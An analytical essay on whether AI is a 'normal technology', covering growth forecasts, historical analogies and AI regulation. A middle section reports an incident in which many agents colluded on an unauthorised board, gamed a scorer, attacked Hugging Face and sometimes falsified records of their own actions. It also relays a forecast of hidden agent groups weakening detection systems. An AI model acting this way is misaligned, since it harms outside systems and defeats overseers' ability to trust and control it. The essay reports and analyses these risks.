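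Explosive growth would require machines to take over physical work as well. Early signs would include robots that can build data centres and more robots, and output that rises quickly in many industries while hours stay flat. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours outside farming barely rose, by 0.2 percent, but output rose by only 2.6 percent and manufacturing productivity fell slightly. Workers' share of business income was 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share falls in all three of Korinek's cases, but it can fall for other reasons too.

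A recession would be hard to interpret as evidence of AI's effect on growth. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November 2026 thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession. Investors could lose money on data centres even if AI made the companies that use it more productive, much as railway shareholders lost fortunes on lines that stayed in use.

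Moll and Imas have publicly bet that American economic growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 8 percent, which is far above what Acemoglu or the median economist expects.

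## Where does the comparison with earlier technologies fail?

Forecasts of slow change mostly assume that AI belongs with steam, electricity and computing. Thompson lists what was normal about such technologies: they produced financial bubbles and monopolies, destroyed some jobs and created others, caused accidents until regulation caught up, and helped both attackers and defenders without ending the world. AI could do all of this and still differ from them in more important ways.

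*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that the speed of adoption cannot show whether AI is like earlier technologies. If hospitals and courts take decades to adopt AI, that shows how slowly institutions change, but the result could still be unlike anything before it. Critics therefore focus on features of AI that engines and motors did not have.

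### What is different about AI?

Unlike a motor, which only turns, an AI agent with a goal chooses its own steps, including some that nobody wanted. The Morris Worm of 1988, a Cornell graduate student's experimental program that spread out of control, is a partial precedent. It infected a tenth of the machines on the internet, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. But the worm followed fixed instructions, so anyone who had studied its code could predict what it would do next, whereas an agent can devise a new plan when the old one fails. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people decide how much access an agent gets, but this is true only if companies set limits and the agents cannot get around them.

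AI systems are also easy to copy. Training a second human expert takes years, whereas a company with one good model can run as many copies as its chips allow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* asks readers to imagine a million John von Neumanns working together at machine speed. Books and ordinary software are easy to copy too, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that instant availability changes much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they recall that many people in the 1990s practised using the internet at work or at a friend's house before they could afford it at home. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They think this makes adoption feel much faster but speeds it up only slightly. Their argument works for tools that people have to learn, but it is weaker when the copies do the work themselves, as when a company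 runs thousands of AI researchers on its own computers.

A third difference is that AI may replace labour in general. Farm workers who lost their jobs to engines could move to factories and offices because engines could not do the work there. If machines could do all mental and physical work cheaply, displaced workers would have no other jobs to move to. The economist Alex Imas expects people to spend more on things whose value depends on the person who provides them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* doubts that such tastes would last, since film and television now earn at least 20 times as much as theatre. It holds this view only weakly, and grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market of 2035.

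In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Nine years later the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and had 55 percent more radiologists, as Ethan Zuckerman recounts in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). Because radiologists do much more than read scans, their experience shows that automating one task does not automate a job, but it is little evidence about machines that could do every task in the job.

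AI also helps to produce its own successors, whereas Thompson notes that cars did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Earlier tools did help people make better tools, though. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 exchange of blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson emphasized this point to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build tools that would help it build still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had a long head start with the most powerful invention of the century, yet it lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community.

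Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse only saves an engineer time, whereas AI can do part of the engineer's thinking. This is a real difference, but estimates of the AI loop's strength are still too close to the threshold to show whether progress will keep accelerating.

Finally, AI's makers do not fully understand it. When Zuckerman learned to program, more than 40 years ago, a program that went wrong had a mistake in its instructions, and a patient programmer could find it. A language model's rules come from training on billions of documents, and nobody writes them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer a related worry, that dangerous abilities may emerge without warning. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match,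 and that these tools were free to everyone and became a core part of defence.

Engineers can also work without a full theory. They relied on tests to build steam engines for more than a century before thermodynamics explained the engines' limits. But tests are less reliable when the system can work out how to cheat on them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### What happened at Hugging Face?

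OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill. It intended each agent to work alone, but an oversight made some of the tasks impossible. Agents looking for ways to cheat discovered one another, and about 1,200 of them went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at the company for METR.

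Within hours, the agents could produce the correct answer to any task in the test. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found the answers, so they spent days trying to learn how the program worked and how to fool it. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about the scoring program rather than for answers.

The agents cooperated to a degree that surprised the investigators. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent falsified part of the record of its own actions, though only in small and obvious trials. Greenblatt adds in a summary that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

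Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their report is still good evidence of what the agents in the transcripts did and why, but not of how easily OpenAI could have stopped them, because the researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

### Two readings of the incident

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thinks the incident refutes the normal-technology view. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, makes a detailed case for alarm in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). More than a thousand agents had worked together for days, whereas six months earlier the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. To Cotra, this felt like more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. She expects that by about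 the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside such a company. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it.

The later steps are much more speculative than the first. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and many stopped when their runs ended. A takeover would require much longer-lasting aims, or a series of tasks in which controlling the company's computers remained useful.

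Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, treat the episode mainly as a security failure. They write that known methods of control would have prevented it, but controlling more capable agents will take new research. They reject the assumption that rogue agents bring an endless list of dangers. In their view, hacking is unusual because agents can do it autonomously, so Kapoor and Narayanan would build defences against it and against other specific threats, such as biological weapons.

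Carelessness at OpenAI cannot explain every such case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) also describes an agent running Anthropic's Claude that tried to manipulate people during a security test that Britain's AI Security Institute had permitted.

Kapoor and Narayanan also see support for their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. Her argument is stronger here, because agents that seldom tried to hide anything from people provide little evidence of how well they could have hidden it.

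The incident did change some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly a system with uneven abilities could improve at hacking.

### Which past cases count as similar?

The Foundation for American Innovation likens the attack to the Morris Worm, an accident that gave institutions time to prepare for worse, while Cotra thinks it resembles the early stages of something that has never happened. Forecasters call the difficulty of choosing which past cases to compare with the reference-class problem. An "outside view" forecast looks at how similar cases turned out, while an "inside view" works through the details of the present one.

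The outside view works well for ordinary plans. In an experiment that Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they gave the right answer, one day before. The method succeeds because a student's next essay is much like the last one. Nobody agrees on what AI is like, and each side can pick the comparison that suits it, a game Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis":

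| Past cases | What they suggest about AI |
|---|---|
| Steam, electricity, computing | Large effects over decades |
| Foraging, farming, industry | A world economy that doubles in weeks |
| The origin of life, the start of human design | A break that no earlier trend could have predicted |
| Prophecies of a new world | Nothing much happens |

The second row comes from Hanson, and it shows that a forecast based entirely on history can be more radical than most forecasts based on the technology. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Three eras of steady growth described the data well, and for comparison he added the earlier growth of animal brains. Each era grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. In Hanson's preferred model, output eventually doubles every 6.3 years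 in the industrial era, or about 329 weeks. Dividing this by each past speed-up gives a forecast for the next era:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | about 2 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | 2.3 weeks |

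An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow several millionfold in a year. Hanson called such results fantastic, but added that a forecast of farming or industry would once have seemed just as fantastic. He expected a new era within about a century. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* reports that he has since named AI as its most likely cause.

Three speed-ups are very little data, and the forecast depends on the choice of equation. A simpler model, which adds the eras together and needs an extra era between farming and modern industry, gives a next doubling time of between about three weeks and four years. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, the simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. His preferred model also implies that by 2020 the economy should have been doubling about every 13 years,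 but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, according to Open Philanthropy. History gives some reason to take a sharp acceleration seriously, but not to expect one of a particular size.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. They disagreed about how likely a single AI program was to go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent, while Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10 percent. Hanson expected explosive growth to spread across many competitors because farming and industry had spread that way, as ideas leaked and rivals copied them.

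Yudkowsky thought that history could not answer the question. Engineers can calculate a rocket's path before launch, and students can learn from their last essay, but neither method works for a new kind of event. He thought we could only reason about causes and accept rough conclusions. For example, Moore's law held while human engineers designed the chips. If designers thought a million times as fast, progress should speed up, though nobody could say by how much.

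Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's reasoning relied on concepts Yudkowsky had largely worked out alone, whereas economists had tested theirs on many different events. Neither man's method led him to predict how AI would be built. Hanson expected computer copies of human brains to come first and Yudkowsky expected programs written by hand, but companies succeeded by training large neural networks on data.

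The comparison with electricity holds better for the wider economy than for AI research or hacking. A hospital that adopts AI faces obstacles much like those that slowed electrification, but an AI company that tests new models on its own computers faces far fewer. It is therefore safer to compare what slows each use of AI than to classify AI as a general-purpose technology or a new kind of intelligence.

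### Could evidence refute the normal-technology view?

Narayanan and Kapoor's core thesis is that a long chain of causes separates gains in AI capability from effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They call this almost tautological, and Casper says the view now survives only as a truism.

But some of the thesis's testable claims turned out to be wrong. The guide says that AI's risks arise when companies deploy it, not while they develop it, yet the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The guide also says that controlling AI does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs, though a year later Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that control was not a solved problem.

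Other parts of the view are harder to test because of how their terms are defined. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI's help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this roughly true by construction, since any better AI also improves the team. A fairer test is whether the person still contributes. In chess, people had stopped adding anything by about 2013, though Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a person with a computer could beat the best computer alone.

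The superintelligence view has a similar weakness. In their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the two camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. Slow growth before then is therefore no evidence against *AI 2027*'s account of what follows, just as a laboratory breakthrough is no evidence against slow diffusion.

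Both sides have nevertheless named observations that would count against them, or made forecasts that could fail:

- Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*
- Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Clear AI victories over trained people at geopolitical forecasting or harmful persuasion would also refute two of their predictions.
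- Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence made slower technological progress than human engineers.
- Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his pattern of growth eras would not continue, so its failure would surprise him only mildly.
- The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and Cotra expects agents capable of a hidden deployment even sooner.

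Narayanan's deadline has almost passed without a clear answer. Agents now finish long programming jobs, but their reliability has improved much less than their accuracy, and nobody defined what "out of the box" required. Yudkowsky's test can't begin until a superintelligence exists. Cotra's forecast has the nearest date, but it is about what agents could do, so a winter without incidents would not refute it. To check the forecast, researchers would have to test agents in an isolated copy of a company's systems.

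Narayanan and Kapoor plan to track when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They accept that agents reaching these thresholds would test their claims about non-technical barriers much more severely. If agents met the threshold for legal work, for instance, and most law firms reorganised around them within two years, the normal-technology view would have failed in a field where its proponents expect a long delay.

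### Other objections to the word "normal"

Some critics reject the word "normal" even though they don't expect superintelligence. Watters thinks people who predict that AI will destroy humanity exaggerate its abilities and ignore society's power to respond. But she also thinks the phrase "normal technology" implies that science always moves towards progress and everyone else has to adapt. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers in postwar America automated factories in ways that suited company owners and the military. On this account, calling a technology normal obscures who chose it.

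Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that technology determines its own course, so Watters is partly attacking a position they do not hold. Her objection still identifies a gap in the comparison with electricity, because the history of factory motors shows how long owners took to install them but cannot show whether schools should use AI or who should decide. Sinha similarly argues that utopian promises and fear of rogue machines both distract the public from the problems that law should address.

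## What can regulators learn from how other technologies are governed?

Lawmakers who worry about a new technology usually borrow rules from an older one. Proposals for AI copy the rules for wiring, cars, medicines, aircraft, uranium and household goods. Each comparison comes with assumptions about what could go wrong and existing tools for preventing it, so choosing one can settle much of a policy before anyone has looked closely at AI.

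### How an analogy shapes a law

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 descriptions of AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. Calling AI a product brings to mind safety tests and consumer law, comparing it to nuclear weapons brings to mind arms races, and comparing it to electricity draws attention to who gains and who loses economically.

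Conclusions about who should own data can depend on what it is compared to. Comparing it to oil implies that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while comparing it to labour implies that it belongs to the people who produced it. Comparing it to sunlight implies that everyone should share it and that privacy matters less.

Metaphors can influence people's policy preferences without fully determining them. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". The virus version made public-health measures more popular, but a majority still preferred tougher policing.

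*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would treat AI as the United States treats nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, each level would require its own safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside AI companies. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, uses railway regulation as a model instead. When railways controlled 90 percent of coal transport, states and Congress regulated their prices. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now control about two thirds of the cloud computing market, so Ali suggests making them treat all customers equally and, if necessary, splitting up their businesses. These measures address monopoly, which a hazard scale does not, but they don't address the danger of an agent breaking out of a test.

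Maas argues that an analogy is more or less suited to a purpose, never simply wrong. Computer-security researchers publish software flaws because the makers can then fix them. This practice is a poor guide to publishing AI methods that help someone deceive voters, because a software update can't make voters harder to deceive. Before copying an older set of rules, regulators therefore need to know what made those rules work and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

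### Rules that learn from accidents

Early electrical wiring caused many fires, and insurers had to pay for them. American insurers backed a testing laboratory in 1894 and helped write the first National Electrical Code in 1897. States and cities adopted the code, and inspectors check new wiring against it. Courts can also make a manufacturer or an electrician pay for damage. The system works because wiring fails in a few well-known ways, and fires are common enough for insurers to predict and small enough to cover.

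Many everyday uses of AI meet these conditions. A chatbot that misstates a shop's refund policy causes small, frequent losses, and the shop can pay for them. Liability works less well for a disaster. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $500 million. It therefore has too little reason to spend on prevention.

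Since 1966, federal regulators have set safety standards for American cars. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and regulators can order a recall if they find a defect. Deaths per 100 million miles driven have fallen from about 5.5 to about 1.3, though better roads and medical care also helped. Recalls work because crashes are frequent enough to reveal a faulty part and registration records show who owns each car.

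A company can recall an AI model more easily than a carmaker can recall a car if the model runs on the company's own computers, because it can switch the model off for everyone at once. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and copy it. AI also has no good equivalent of crash statistics, since a car crash is hard to hide, but a firm that loses money through an AI system's mistake may tell nobody.

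Aviation has a good way of learning from rare accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not write rules or punish anyone, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. Flight recorders preserve evidence, and pilots can report near misses in confidence. Airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, so a lesson from one crash can prevent others, and every airline loses business when people are afraid to fly.

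AI agents leave written transcripts, which should make their failures easier to study than a wreck. But the companies hold the transcripts, and METR had no legal power to demand them when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. A public investigator with that power would be fairly easy to create, and its findings could spread quickly because only a few companies build the most capable models. But accident investigation, like car recalls and liability, only prevents repeats of disasters that have already happened.

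### Checks before sale

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine made with a poisonous solvent. Congress then required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and since 1962 companies have also had to show that the drugs work. Companies test each drug on progressively larger groups of people, and regulators decide whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

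Testing drugs before sale works because a drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and it acts much the same in a trial as at home. Some AI tools are similar enough to be tested this way. For example, a trial in real hospitals would probably have exposed the failings of Epic's sepsis tool before other hospitals bought it. But a general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer may change it every few weeks. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell a test from real work. Regulators could still require tests for a few specific dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, but passing them would not show that the model was safe in general.

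European product law relies more on manufacturers. It sets broad safety requirements for goods such as toys and lifts, and standards bodies work out the technical details. For most products the manufacturer checks its own work and adds a CE mark, while riskier ones need an outside inspection. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows this model. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. For instance, the maker of a program that screens job applicants has to manage the program's risks, keep records and let people oversee it.

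Product law works best when a product has a known purpose and stays the same after sale. Maas's review adds that treating AI as a product can miss risks that arise during development and rights violations that are hard to describe as harm to a consumer. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but risks can arise during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

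The Act goes beyond product law in its rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whatever people use the models for. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

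### Can governments control AI like uranium?

The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to account for nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build weapons. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to produce, and inspectors can weigh them. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

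In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with the advantage of a physical bottleneck. They say AI has no comparable bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading models within months.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes a great many. But chips have many harmless uses, and developers need fewer of them each year to reach the same result. If the computing power needed to train a given model keeps halving about every eight months, a model that needed 10^25 operations in August 2025 would need only an eighth as many two years later, well below the EU's threshold. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall like this.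 Anyone who steals a trained model's file can also copy it, which is impossible with uranium.

Chips are also hard to track. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Nvidia chips diverted to China through another firm, Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Chip controls may still slow a rival down or show where the largest training runs are happening. Kapoor and Narayanan call American export controls on chips a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree, but they are much more doubtful that such controls can keep dangerous abilities out of reach for long.

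### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan therefore oppose nonproliferation as the main defence. They argue that a government enforcing it would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to leading companies' models, then add further restrictions as rivals caught up. They ask supporters where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

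In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also object that central control of AI concentrates power. If three licensed companies held all the capable models, the officials who granted the licences would have great influence over what others could build. The system would also have a single point of failure. Someone who stole one model, or found a much cheaper way to train one, could attack a society that had relied on the ban on unlicensed models and prepared no other defence.

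They cite American controls on encryption as a warning. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals, so they restricted exports of the software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example shows that a government can mistake a useful defence for a threat, but the comparison with AI is limited because encryption cannot plan an attack.

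Resilience means spreading defences across society. To defend against computer attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend paying people who find and report flaws, and using AI to test the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. To defend against biological attacks, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and governments could track access to dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

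But resilience is politically difficult, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. A president can restrict a few AI companies quickly, while protecting thousands of hospitals takes money, new laws and cooperation between agencies. They say resilience puts no costs on AI companies, but taxpayers and hospitals would have to pay for it. If a government is too disorganised to do this, it may have to choose between flawed restrictions and very little protection.

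Kapoor and Narayanan's other main goal is to reduce uncertainty, for example by studying how people use AI and recording what goes wrong. Better evidence would let governments choose defences that fit the dangers. After the incidents of summer 2026, they also called for companies to be liable for what their agents do and for standards on how AI companies govern themselves. They would rather spend additional money on controlling agents than on alignment.

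### What if there is no time to recover?

Resilience depends on a society surviving the initial harm and having time to respond. People who fear superintelligence doubt both. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected that AI would begin repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years and gain abilities that would make today's judgements about what AI cannot do irrelevant. A society that permanently lost control to such a system could not recover or use what it had learned to try again.

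The argument does not depend on superintelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Suppose a new germ has infected 100 people and the number doubles every three days. After a month there are about 100,000 infections, and each week of delay multiplies the total by five. A government that starts designing a vaccine then will be far too late to stop the first wave.

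But much of what Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience happens before any attack. Screening DNA orders can stop someone from making the germ, and stockpiled masks are ready on the first day. The objection is therefore strongest against plans that rely on repair and compensation, and against leaving the most capable systems uncontrolled until one causes serious harm.

A delay of a few months could also be more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Anthropic has given selected organisations early access to a model unusually good at hacking, so they can repair their software before attackers have a similar one. Kapoor and Narayanan call this important but insufficient, and agree that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Restrictions may therefore help if governments use the delay to build defences.

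### Light or strict rules?

Regulators have to choose before they know which view is right. In the table below, the invented figures count all the harm from each choice, including benefits that people miss because of the rules:

| | AI behaves like earlier technologies | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 100 |
| Strict rules | 5 | 40 |

If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, strict rules cause a loss of 5 through delayed products and weaker competition. If it does not, light rules allow a catastrophe with a loss of 100, which strict rules would reduce to 40. If p is the chance that AI breaks the pattern, the expected loss is 100p under light rules and 5(1 − p) + 40p under strict rules. Strict rules are therefore better when p is above 5/65, or about 8 percent.

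The result depends just as much on whether strict rules work. If attackers could easily get around them, and the rules cut the damage only from 100 to 90, strict rules would be better only if p were above 33 percent. If strict rules concentrated AI in a few companies and this pushed the damage above 100, no value of p would justify the rules. Someone who expects superintelligence soon can therefore still oppose licensing.

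In this example, both policies have an expected cost of about 7.7 when p is 8 percent. A government that could find out which world it was in before choosing would reduce that to 3.1. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on reducing uncertainty, provided the evidence arrives in time.

It also matters which mistakes a government can undo. Choosing wrongly costs an extra 5 if the rules are too strict and an extra 60 if they are too light. Suppose these costs build up evenly over ten years, and that a government discovers its mistake after one year. If it can then change course, the mistake costs only a tenth as much:

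| Mistakes that the government can undo | Strict rules are better if p is above |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8% |
| Rules that are too strict | 0.8% |
| Rules that are too light | 45% |

People who fear superintelligence think that a government can repeal a bad law but cannot undo a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that controls on AI could permanently expand government power, because each new digital technology would bring demands for similar controls. There are precedents for both repeal and permanence. The United States abandoned its strictest limits on encryption, but the surveillance that expanded after terrorists began using dynamite did not disappear.

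Nobody has a reliable value for p. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will outperform top experts don't provide one, because such systems might still be safe or spread slowly. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report on European policy, warns that governments that bet heavily on one future will be unprepared for the others. It recommends 20 measures that do well in all five futures it examines.

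### American rules in 2026

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. This resembles the approval of medicines, except that companies can decline. The order states that it does not require licensing, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

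The action against Anthropic used a legal tool designed to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, but its effect was more like a car recall. The action worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. It ended after 19 days, so at least some strict measures are easy to undo.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more "extraordinary", and so harder to justify, if it has these features:

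- It responds to expected harm, not harm that has already happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws.

The withdrawal order clearly had the last feature. Whether a rule for AI companies has the second depends on the danger it addresses. A company is only indirectly responsible when a criminal misuses its model, but much more directly responsible when its own agents attack someone.

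In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation. The accord is not legally binding, but the companies and a White House task force agreed on deadlines for it on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Control standards and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

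This accord is closest to the early electrical codes, but the incentives differ. The insurers who backed electrical testing had a reason to want strict tests because they lost money when a building burned down, whereas an AI company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

California, New York and Illinois already have binding laws that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, much as airlines have to report serious incidents to investigators. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's decisions about how to apply its law to affect AI rules in the rest of the country and abroad.

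Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Closest older model | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluators, but no binding federal safety standards | Electrical testing and accident reporting | Revised bill |
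| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Medicines | Newly introduced bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Inspectors at nuclear plants | Discussion draft |

The first FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had bipartisan support and would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act's original Republican sponsor has not formally joined the revised version.

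The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that now has support from both parties. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws and would add civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's AI systems gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues point out that officials could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The power to limit inputs is closer to nuclear safeguards than to medicines regulation, because no medicines regulator controls how fast drug companies learn.

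Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028. That would be too late if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. On the normal-technology view, 18 months is a reasonable time to hire evaluators and write standards.

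Another dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Officials would need strong evidence about a model that its developer understands much better than they do.

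None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of September, 11 AI bills had passed committees but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### What both camps accept

The people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* found it easier to agree on policy than on the future. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for a firm disagreement about the next few years and failed to find one. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted the joint statement that Kapoor and colleagues published that November. It supports several measures:

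- **Control:** Developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build safeguards that work even if it is. Current systems should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, companies or government decisions.
- **Openness:** Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine models both during training and afterwards. Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need better legal protection.
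- **Government expertise:** Officials should be able to evaluate models themselves and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot provide.
- **Use:** AI should generally spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it too.
- **Self-improvement:** Governments should watch for a rapid, secret increase in AI capabilities, because secrecy would prevent outsiders from overseeing it.

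Most of these measures are useful under both the light and the strict rules in the table. An audit costs little if AI is a normal technology, and it may give early warning if AI is not. There is less agreement about more advanced systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safeguards other than alignment to keep working, while *AI 2027* predicts that they will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. *AI 2027* also says that handing AI some important decisions might eventually make sense, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe.

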